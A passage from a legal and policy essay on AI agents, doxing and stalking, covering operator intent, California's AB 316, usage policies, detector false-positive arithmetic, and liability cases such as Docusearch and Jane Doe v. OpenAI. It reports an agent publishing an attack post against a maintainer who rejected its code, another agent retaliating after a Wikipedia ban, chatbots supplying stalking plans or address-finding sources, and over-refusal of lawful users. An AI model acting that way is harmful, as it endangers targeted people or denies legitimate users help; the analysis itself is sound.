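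The operator's instruction that the agent respond however it wanted suggests indifference to how it responded, not an intent to harass. Recklessness is more plausible, because the operator gave the agent a confrontational personality and the ability to publish, with very little supervision. But if the operator didn't actually recognise the risk, they were at most negligent.

An operator who told an agent not to ask questions because they were tired of routine messages about code doesn't meet the U.S. Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Under that test, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Even if an operator did meet the test, courts can treat wilful blindness only as equivalent to knowledge, not as an intent to harass.

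The operator's position was worse after the agent reported the reaction, because they then knew what it had done and still left both the agent and the post online. If the agent had attacked another maintainer during those six days, they could hardly have claimed not to know the risk. According to Shambaugh, it made no further attacks. If the operator's account is false and they ordered the first attack, that order would be direct evidence of what they wanted.

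Even a human who deliberately wrote the post would probably not have committed federal stalking. The post and the link might count as two acts, but they were part of an argument over who may contribute to a public software project. An unfair and insulting blog post usually doesn't show an intent to harass in the narrow sense the court adopted in *Yung*. Doxing laws don't fit well either, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the post revealed Shambaugh's home address. He had already gotten his personal information removed from data brokers' sites.

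Defamation is a more natural claim if the post contained false statements of fact. In the United States, Shambaugh would have to prove at least negligence. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, point out that a Canadian plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence. They suggest that giving an agent its role and objectives could make an operator liable for helping to publish a defamatory post.

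The HIIG commentary makes a related distinction between responsibility for a particular statement and responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful ones. When no human chose the words, it favours responsibility for the system. That seems sensible, but showing that somebody ran a dangerous system doesn't make it easier to apply a harassment law that requires intent.

404 Media reports in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* that another agent wrote angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. Future operators who have read about both incidents and still give an agent similar freedom may find it hard to deny knowing the risk. But that would be evidence of recklessness, not of a wish to harass the next person who rejects the agent's work.

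### California's AB 316

California law bars one defence the landlord might raise, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, denies this defence to anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used. The law can therefore cover a developer, an operator or a user.

Even without that defence, the plaintiff must still prove intent. Suppose the landlord's agent had also posted the woman's home address in the running club's group, and she sued the landlord under California's civil doxing law. He couldn't avoid liability by saying the agent acted on its own, but she would have to prove that he meant to frighten her and to get others to harass or injure her. He could truthfully answer that he only wanted his rent.

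The two arguments may rely on the same evidence. The landlord would want to show the court his instructions, which said nothing about her address. AB 316 should not prevent him from using them to show what he intended, even though they also suggest that the agent acted autonomously. A judge would have to let him deny his own intent without letting him avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

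AB 316 is more useful in a negligence claim, where the woman would have to show that the landlord was careless and that his carelessness caused her harm. Without the law, he could argue that the agent's independent decision broke the connection between his carelessness and her harm, as a stranger's deliberate act sometimes does. AB 316 rules out that defence, but it still lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. The landlord might still win if he had given the agent access only to a payment reminder system and it had somehow got into a social media account.

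AB 316 doesn't help a prosecutor in the same way, because it applies to claims by plaintiffs. In a criminal case, the state would still have to prove that the landlord himself had the mental state the offence requires.

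## Can an agent tell a harassing request from a legitimate one?

An agent can't tell a harassing request from a legitimate one by the request alone, because a stalker and a lawful user may type the same words. It can do better if it also considers the rest of the conversation and the account's history. But harassing requests are presumably rare, so most of the people flagged by even a good detector would be innocent. An agent could instead rely less on guessing purpose, for instance by refusing to give anyone a home address, but that would also hinder legitimate users.

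### The same request from different people

Besides landlords and reporters, many people have good reasons to look somebody up. A process server often has to deliver court papers in person. A creditor may need to find a borrower who has moved. Somebody meeting a stranger from a dating app may want to check his name and criminal record first, and an abuse survivor may want to know whether the man who hurt her has moved closer.

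A process server and a harassing former partner could both ask an agent to "find out where she lives now and when she is usually at home." The overlap is worst for survivors. A woman who is afraid of her former partner might tell an agent to report every morning on where he seems to be, and he could give the same instruction, with only the name changed, to monitor her. An agent that has only the instruction to go on must treat them alike, however capable it is.

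### What the agent has to go on

Harassing requests are easiest to catch when the user admits to a bad purpose. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes how Futurism asked Grok what the user would do to an ex "if I were a stalker". Grok replied with a plan in several phases that named spyware to install, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined. Real stalkers seldom admit their purpose, so the reporters also tried milder wording, such as wanting to "surprise" a girl at school. Grok suggested working out her usual route between classes, and the other chatbots again resisted.

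That test included no process servers or survivors. A chatbot that refused everyone would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show whether the other four can tell such users from stalkers. A victim who wants to know what a stalker might try next can also use alarming words.

The rest of the conversation may reveal a motive that the request leaves out, as it did when the Florida man told ChatGPT about his plans to kill his former girlfriend. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows Claude to stay wary after a user mentions wanting to hurt someone, even if he then claims to be joking. The user may be able to avoid that wariness by starting a new chat. He can also split the job into harmless-looking steps, which is how the agent in *Profiling for Pennies* avoided most refusals. A survivor's conversation may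 look worse than a stalker's, because she may write at length about violence and one particular man.

Account history is harder to fake than a user's claims about themselves. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that users will discover which claims get results, so in the long run a model can trust only signals that are hard to imitate. Its example is a user whose long chat history credibly shows that she is a nurse. A process server with a year of questions about court filings would be believable for the same reason. But a survivor who opened her account this morning because she is frightened has no history. The number of searches is also a poor guide, since the former partner needs to find only one person, while the process server may look up fifty strangers a week.

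An agent can't reliably identify a harassing request by the kind of information requested, although this test seems more objective. A home address is more dangerous to disclose than a job title, but a process server needs the address, and a former partner who is stalking someone may need only the timetable of that person's running club, which looks harmless.

Whether the subject is a public figure also matters, because people have good reasons to examine how officials do their jobs. Handing over an official's home address can still be dangerous, as the Minnesota shootings showed, but a reporter checking where a councillor lives needs that address.

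### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target", and it applies the same purpose test to unmasking pseudonymous accounts. Under this rule, the landlord and the reporter, but not the former partner, may compile a dossier on the woman. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record of changes to the company's terms.

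The same policy has a stricter rule for tracking. It prohibits monitoring a person's movements, online activities or associations without consent, without limiting the ban to harmful purposes. It exempts journalism that isn't a cover for prohibited purposes, but it doesn't exempt survivors. Read literally, the policy forbids both the woman's daily reports on her former partner and his on her.

Anthropic's separate guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, prohibits using agents to build profiles based on "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", again without mentioning purpose. Almost any dossier describes somebody's personal circumstances, so the guidance seems to prohibit much that the main policy allows, even though it is supposed to illustrate that policy.

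OpenAI relies more on the type of information. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, don't allow users to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. A good motive doesn't exempt a user, so whether a request is allowed depends largely on what counts as private.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's rules for how its models should respond, says that a model must refuse requests for private or sensitive information even if it is available online. Whether something is private depends partly on context, so a model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. If a user wants to propose a partnership to a company and asks for all its employees' home addresses, the model should refuse to give them and suggest a better way to make contact.

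The *Model Spec* also makes an exception for restricted material that the user has pasted into the chat. A model may summarise or reformat this material, because the user already has it, but may not add to it or infer missing parts. The exception does little to address aggregation, so the former partner could paste in a people-search report, a staff page and a set of race results, and ask for a single profile.

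Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, but allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. A reporter could claim this exception more easily than a survivor, because the survivor's request would mostly benefit her own safety. xAI had a much shorter rule for Grok. ConductAtlas quotes a May 2026 version that prohibits "stalking, doxing, or phishing", and xAI introduced a new policy in August.

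Anthropic's purpose test makes sense as a rule for users, who know why they want a dossier, but it is much harder for a model to apply. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves or their intentions. OpenAI's approach is easier for a model to apply, but it also refuses the process server, who has done nothing wrong.

Models also don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other language models to judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average. Those prompts covered many subjects besides privacy, and newer models may do better. When people run models at home, compliance depends largely on the user. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3, an older model that anyone can download, forbids inferring sensitive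 information about people without legally required consent, but Meta can't see how downloaded copies are used.

### Refusing an address, then explaining where to find one

In EPIC's January 2026 test, four chatbots refused to provide a home address, but two of them then explained where to look. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, describes asking Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" After they refused, he asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find one. Gemini named four people-search sites, described one as a popular free option, and suggested searching property tax, voter and court records. ChatGPT listed similar kinds of sources without naming any people-search sites, then named ten when he asked for the top ten. Both warned him that using an address to stalk or harass somebody is illegal.

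Sherman finds the answers troubling, and Gemini's slightly worse because it saved the user a step. His question didn't name anybody, so the test can't show how the chatbots would have responded to a real name. He accepts that anyone could find the same sites with a search engine. Withholding the list would make it a little harder for both the former partner and the process server to find someone.

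Developers regard some refusals as mistakes. The *Model Spec* counts it as a violation if a model refuses to give out the mayor's office number or list local estate agents with their contact details. Anthropic tells Claude never to see an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. To measure wrong refusals for dossiers, a test would have to pair each stalker's request with a matching one from somebody with a lawful reason, then count both the lawful requests refused and the stalkers' requests answered. The EPIC and Futurism tests covered only the stalkers' requests.

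### Why a good detector would mostly flag innocent people

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent receives a million requests to look up people, and one in a thousand is meant to harass. A detector catches 90% of the harassing requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
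| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 requests the detector flags, or 1.8%, are harassing. It also misses 100 harassing requests.

Even if the detector caught all 1,000 stalkers, the share of flagged requests that are harassing would rise only to 2%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, nearly half of the flagged requests would be harassing. That would be difficult, because the false alarms would probably involve the people whose requests most resemble a stalker's, including survivors.

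Human reviewers could check the flagged requests. Google uses both automated systems and human review to detect misuse, according to a help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Checking 50,850 requests at five minutes each would take more than 4,200 hours. Reviewers would also see the same ambiguous conversations as the software, many of which contain nothing to show whether the request is harassing or legitimate.

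A flagged request is still about 18 times as likely to be harassment as the average request. That might justify withholding an address or asking the user a question, but not banning the account or calling the police.

Whether a flag justifies refusing a request depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile if helping one harasser does more than about 55 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user. That is plausible if the harasser may kill somebody and the typical legitimate user loses an afternoon. It is less plausible if the harasser can buy the same address elsewhere for a few dollars, because refusing prevents much less harm.

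Anthropic's constitution similarly suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and others are fine even if most users mean harm. The constitution doesn't say where a request for a home address falls between these extremes.

### Safeguards that don't depend on guessing

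An agent could refuse to give anyone a private person's home address or daily routine. The rule would apply to everyone, so a harassing former partner couldn't get around it by lying about his reasons. But a process server would have to pay a data broker or search property records, and a survivor might not learn that her abuser has moved to the next street.

The agent could reduce these harms by answering a narrower question. It could tell the reporter whether the councillor lives in her district, or tell the survivor whether the man lives within five miles, without disclosing an address. The company would have to limit such answers, because a user could identify one home among a million with twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

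To enforce the rule against disclosing routines, an agent would also need to check the finished dossier, because a filter that examines each fact separately would miss a routine that can be inferred from several facts together.

An AI company could ask users to state their purpose, as some paid data services do, but an abusive former partner would lie. Honest users might find the question harder to answer, because a survivor would have to tell the company about the abuse and a reporter might have to reveal an unpublished story. The question would be more useful if the company used the answer to limit what the agent provided. For example, a user who says he is checking on a woman before a date could get confirmation of her name and any public criminal record, but not her address, so lying about a date wouldn't help a former partner find her.

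Verifying identity would discourage some people who rely on being anonymous. Since July, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. But checking the former partner's passport wouldn't reveal his intent. A professional licence is better evidence of purpose, though requiring one would exclude survivors and many reporters. A licence also doesn't guarantee that a request is legitimate, since Rebecca Schaeffer's killer got her address through a private investigator. Identity checks also create records that could endanger a survivor if they leaked.

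Opt-outs would let the subject decide instead. They would work like Daniel's Law notices but be open to everyone. The agent could then refuse every request for the woman's address without considering the user's motives. But she may not realise that she needs to opt out until somebody has found her. Debtors could use opt-outs to avoid creditors, and the former partner could use one to stop her agent from warning her that he had moved nearby. A company could make an exception for users with a protection order against the subject, but it would have to check that each order was genuine.

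## When is the company behind the agent liable for what a user does?

If an agent gives the former partner the woman's address and he attacks her, the company that runs the agent has probably committed no crime, but it might have to pay damages for negligence. Complicity in a crime requires knowledge and a wish to help, and a company that sells a general-purpose agent rarely has either. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. In 2003, New Hampshire's highest court held that a company selling personal information owed that care to a woman murdered by its customer. No American court appears to have applied the ruling to an AI company. The outcome could depend on whether anyone had warned the company about the user, and on whether Section 230, which protects online services, covers what the agent wrote.

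### The broker that found Amy Boyer

In the New Hampshire case, a mother's privacy claim over her daughter's work address failed. Justice Dalianis (2003) writes in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* that in July 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online investigation service, $20 for the date of birth of the daughter, Amy Boyer. Docusearch found several Amy Boyers but not the right one, so he supplied her home address. Over the next six weeks he bought her Social Security number, a search that confirmed where she lived, and her workplace address. He spent $204 in all, after a refund for a failed search.

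Docusearch got the work address through a subcontractor, who telephoned Boyer and lied about her own identity and her reason for calling. In October, Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer as she left and then killed himself. He had kept a website that mentioned stalking and killing her. EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case* quotes him as saying it was obscene what one could find out about people on the internet.

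Boyer's mother had more success with negligence than with privacy. People normally have no duty to protect others from criminals, because they may assume that everyone will obey the law. New Hampshire makes an exception when someone's conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". The court noted that stalkers sometimes use investigators to find victims, and that thieves can use a Social Security number to steal an identity. It concluded that these dangers were foreseeable enough to require investigators and information brokers to take reasonable care before disclosing a person's details to a client.

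The court added that this was especially true when the investigator didn't know the client or his purpose. That reasoning would weaken an AI company's defense that it didn't know who the user was or why they wanted the information.

The state's judges didn't decide whether Docusearch had been careless or whether any carelessness caused the murder, because the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had asked them only to clarify state law. They also didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. The case later settled, so no jury answered those questions. Later courts seem to have done little to develop the duty. The same federal court relied on the ruling later that year in a case against Wal-Mart, but on a separate point about the commercial use of people's names.

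The court held that the subcontractor's lie could violate New Hampshire's consumer protection law, and that the person deceived could sue even though she had bought nothing. This could matter more as agents become able to use email and telephones. An agent that writes to the woman's employer pretending to be a courier would be doing much the same thing as the subcontractor.

### How similar is an AI company?

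A firm that advertises an agent for finding people closely resembles Docusearch. A laboratory that offers a general assistant is less similar, because most of its customers want help with other tasks. If the firm built its service on the laboratory's model, the firm, not the laboratory, chose the customers and the advertising.

An agent may know more about its user than Docusearch did. Docusearch had a name, a telephone number and a suspicious series of orders about one woman, while an agent may have a conversation in which the user explains how he feels about the person he is asking about. An agent could also have searched for Youens's name and perhaps found his website within seconds. But if the company had a duty to investigate its customers, it would have to compile a dossier on everyone who requested one.

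The company would have a better argument if the woman's address was already on a free people-search site. Her former partner could probably have found it without an agent, which makes it harder to prove that the company caused the attack. Youens, by contrast, couldn't easily have obtained Boyer's Social Security number himself. The company might still owe a duty of care, because the New Hampshire court applied that duty to a work address that it didn't regard as private.

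The First Amendment is a larger uncertainty. The federal court had asked only about New Hampshire law, so the judges did not need to consider whether the First Amendment allows a company to be held liable for providing accurate information. The newspaper in *Florida Star* had also been found negligent at trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. However, Docusearch sold to a single buyer and obtained the work address by deception, so the woman's lawyers could argue that her case is closer to Boyer's.

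### Why complicity is hard to prove

Under federal law, a person who aids a crime can be guilty of it only if he knows about the crime and wants it to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court still uses a phrase from a 1938 appeals court opinion, that he must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

Suppose the former partner tells an agent that he plans to wait outside the woman's home with a knife, and the agent gives him her address. No employee read the threat, so nobody at the company knew about the plan or wanted it to succeed. The investigator who sells a dossier to a client after hearing that he will use it to terrify the woman is in a much worse legal position. The investigator knowingly helps with a particular crime, so a jury might infer that he joined in the crime, even if he cared mostly about his fee.

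Some states have lesser offences, such as criminal facilitation in New York. A person can be guilty of it if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and his help contributes to a felony. A prosecutor would still need to find a person at the company who held that belief.

Civil claims for aiding and abetting face a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook over an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had treated the group like any other user and the family had shown no meaningful connection between the companies' help and the attack.

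An agent does more for its user than Twitter did for the Islamic State, because it researches a specific person at his request. The justices also left open whether a company could be liable for providing an ordinary service in an unusual way or selling especially dangerous goods. The woman could use both points, but she would still have to show that the company knowingly took part.

General knowledge that some customers are criminals isn't enough to make a company liable. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers even though they knew some sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because indifference to what customers do is different from helping them do it. An AI company likewise knows that some of its millions of users must be stalkers.

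The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued the internet provider Cox over customers who pirated songs. The companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a provider is not liable merely for knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). Seven justices joined the opinion, and the other two agreed only with the result.

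According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider can now be liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. This is a copyright rule, but judges may find it useful in other areas. A product advertised as a way to find an ex who has moved and doesn't want to be found would be much harder to defend than a general assistant, which has many lawful uses.

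In June, the Supreme Court also decided a case in which members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the justices ruled six to three that courts can't create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover aiding and abetting. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* describes the ruling as largely ending suits against companies for aiding abuses by foreign governments. The decision concerns those two statutes and doesn't prevent the woman from bringing an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

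### Is the dossier the company's own content?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If the former partner posts the woman's address on a forum, she generally can't sue the forum for publishing it. The protection doesn't apply to federal criminal prosecutions or to information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

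A woman profiled in a dossier has a good argument that it is the company's own content, because the agent selected the facts and wrote the text. If the agent inferred that she runs alone on Tuesdays, nobody else provided that information. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might go beyond what Section 230 protects, but his remark was not a ruling.

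Two appeals court decisions about data brokers also help her. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold private telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain. The court held that the site had helped develop the information and so wasn't protected. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), a background-check site allegedly replaced the details of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court held that, if so, the site was partly responsible for the content. An agent that attributes a namesake's eviction to the woman contributes to the error in a similar way.

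The company would reply that its agent only collects and arranges what other people have published. Section 230's definitions partly support this, because they cover providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or that search and reorganise it. Courts also tend to ask who contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If the agent copied the woman's address from a people-search site, the company could say that the site supplied the only harmful part and that the agent worked like a search engine.

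A court might therefore find that Section 230 protects the company for some parts of a dossier but not others. The copied address is the most likely to be protected and the inferred running routine the least. It is less clear how Section 230 would apply to the harm from aggregation, because other people wrote the individual facts but only the agent combined them.

Courts have mostly decided early generative AI cases on issues other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and Walters hadn't shown that the company was negligent. In *Garcia*, the case about a teenager and a companion chatbot, the judge let negligence and product liability claims proceed but didn't base her decision on Section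 230. The parties later agreed to settle. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI system's own answers.

### Negligence and defective products

Plaintiffs who sue AI companies over violence by a user usually claim negligence, a defective product, or both. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about his mother (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over two deaths while state cases continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

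OpenAI set out its defence more fully in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also relied on freedom of speech, but a victim's widow replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

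In November 2026, a North Carolina man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife try to kill him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that the suit alleges ChatGPT gave her a personalised plan for the murder and for getting away with it. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts this as the tenth homicide ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years, although this husband survived. These are all allegations, and they mostly concern what a chatbot encouraged people to do rather than whom it helped them find.

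Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because they don't always have to prove carelessness. They can argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A bystander can often sue, not just the buyer. The woman might claim that a safer agent would never give out a private person's home address.

A product liability claim would be difficult for her because this area of law traditionally covers things rather than ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An agent's dossier contains information, like the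 encyclopaedia, but a man who uses it to find someone's home is using it more like a chart. In *Garcia*, the judge separated defects in the app from the ideas it expressed. A missing safeguard for addresses might count as a defect, although a company would argue that the woman was really objecting to what the agent wrote.

### The stalking victim who sued OpenAI

In the case closest to the former partner's, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI on April 9, 2026, under the name Jane Doe. Her law firm's complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o model reinforced two beliefs held by her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur: first that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea, and then that Doe had abused him.

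According to the complaint, ChatGPT wrote dozens of reports about Doe after the breakup, styled as psychological assessments. One gave her an integrity score of 26% and him 96%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Doe says he later threatened her, and that he used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting she was dead, which he sent to her and her relatives.

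Unlike the dossiers that a search agent compiles, these reports consisted largely of the man's accusations, rearranged to look scientific, and the complaint doesn't allege that ChatGPT found Doe's address. Section 230 could be less useful to OpenAI here because its model produced the scores and diagnoses. Doe can also argue that the reports were false. A woman whose former partner received her correct address couldn't make that argument, though it may be easier to see how an address led to an attack.

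Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI allegedly knew. In August 2025, its automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal that day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. He soon wrote to the company's safety team and included a link to a report that named Doe. In November, Doe complained to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more and that he kept his access.

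The complaint quotes emails from OpenAI that support part of this account, but Doe didn't have the man's chat logs. She relied on the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails he had copied her on. Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Her lawyers treat a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a warning of violence, but Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), thinks it probably referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women harms the fetus.

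Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe asked for urgent protection and faster access to evidence. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts, but she feared it would restore them again.

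Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6. OpenAI had argued that barring someone from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his freedom of speech. Volokh shares that concern, partly because the man wasn't a party to the case and couldn't defend himself, but he sees no such problem if OpenAI itself chooses to ban a user. The order was a temporary precaution, and there seems to be no later ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

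Doe's claims include negligent entrustment, which usually involves someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. OpenAI controlled the account much as an owner controls a car, and Doe says it returned the account to a man it knew was dangerous. The comparison is weaker on causation, because the man could have opened another account or used a different chatbot. California's AB 316 prevents OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the AI's autonomy, but the company can still argue that the man was at fault.

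### What a warning changes

A victim's complaint affects some legal arguments much more than others. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the woman tells a company that her former partner is using its agent to stalk her, and the company does nothing.

| Claim or defence | Effect of her complaint |
|---|---|
| Criminal complicity | Helps prove that somebody at the company knew, but not that anyone wanted to help him |
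| Civil aiding and abetting | Connects the company's help to a particular victim, though continuing an ordinary service may still not be enough |
| Negligence | Makes the harm much easier to foresee and gives the company an obvious way to reduce it |
| Defective design | Changes little, because the design was the same before she complained |
| Section 230 | Changes nothing if the information came from someone else |

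The last row reflects two cases that resemble doxing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received threats and told AOL, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his warnings. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on a dating app to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. Grindr allegedly ignored repeated complaints, but another appeals court rejected most of the victim's claims under Section 230. In both cases, a user had written the harmful posts, so a company can't rely on these rulings as easily if its agent wrote the dossier.

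A negligence claim depends on whether the company had a duty to act on the warning. California's highest court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. An AI company has no such professional relationship with its users, although Doe also accuses OpenAI of providing unlicensed psychological counselling.

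A company can also take on a duty voluntarily, another exception the New Hampshire court recognised. Doe says OpenAI promised to take "appropriate action". Her lawyers could argue that this was a commitment to protect her, particularly if she relied on it and didn't seek help elsewhere. A routine acknowledgement from a support desk is fairly weak evidence of such a commitment.

Most dossier subjects won't be able to complain, because they don't know about the agent. Doe knew only because her former boyfriend sent her what it produced. The company's systems are therefore more likely to detect a dangerous user first, as they did with the Florida man who described plans to kill his former girlfriend.

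*Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that OpenAI made an emergency disclosure about a man who used ChatGPT, which reached the local sheriff through the FBI in May 2026. Detectives compared his chats with harassing anonymous messages that a woman had saved, and found details that only he was likely to have known. He pleaded guilty, and his sentence includes two years of GPS monitoring and a ban on contacting her. Federal law allows communications providers to disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it.

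The case also shows how difficult the decision can be. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article from the South Korean news site iNews24. The article also says he discussed the killing in March, weeks before the disclosure reached the sheriff. If he had killed her in April, her family would have wanted to know when OpenAI's systems first flagged him and whether an employee had read the messages.

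Under OpenAI's policy, as 박 describes it, a specialist team reviews conversations about seriously harming others and may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat. Plaintiffs could cite such reports as evidence that reasonable care is feasible. That might discourage companies from looking for dangerous users, since a company that finds one and does nothing is easier to sue. The New Hampshire ruling could instead encourage them to look, because the court treated a broker's ignorance of its client as a reason for more care.

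Companies also can't simply ban every user someone complains about, because the former partner could accuse the woman of stalking him. A careful company would at least have a person read the relevant chats before deciding.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Besides enforcing the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The subject of a secret dossier can hardly avoid being injured by it, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended the injury.

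The agency has used this power against companies whose services were obviously useful to stalkers. It brought the *Accusearch* case over the sale of telephone records, and in 2021 it banned SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business. A firm that markets an agent for secretly tracking a former partner would be an equally natural target.

The FTC has been less willing to pursue a general AI tool over what its users might do. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate detailed fake reviews, arguing that the company had given users the means to deceive others. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, concluding that its complaint hadn't shown a violation. A company that offers a general assistant could cite that reversal if the FTC objected to dossiers the assistant compiled, though the argument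 would be weaker if the company had ignored complaints like Doe's.

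## How do other countries answer?

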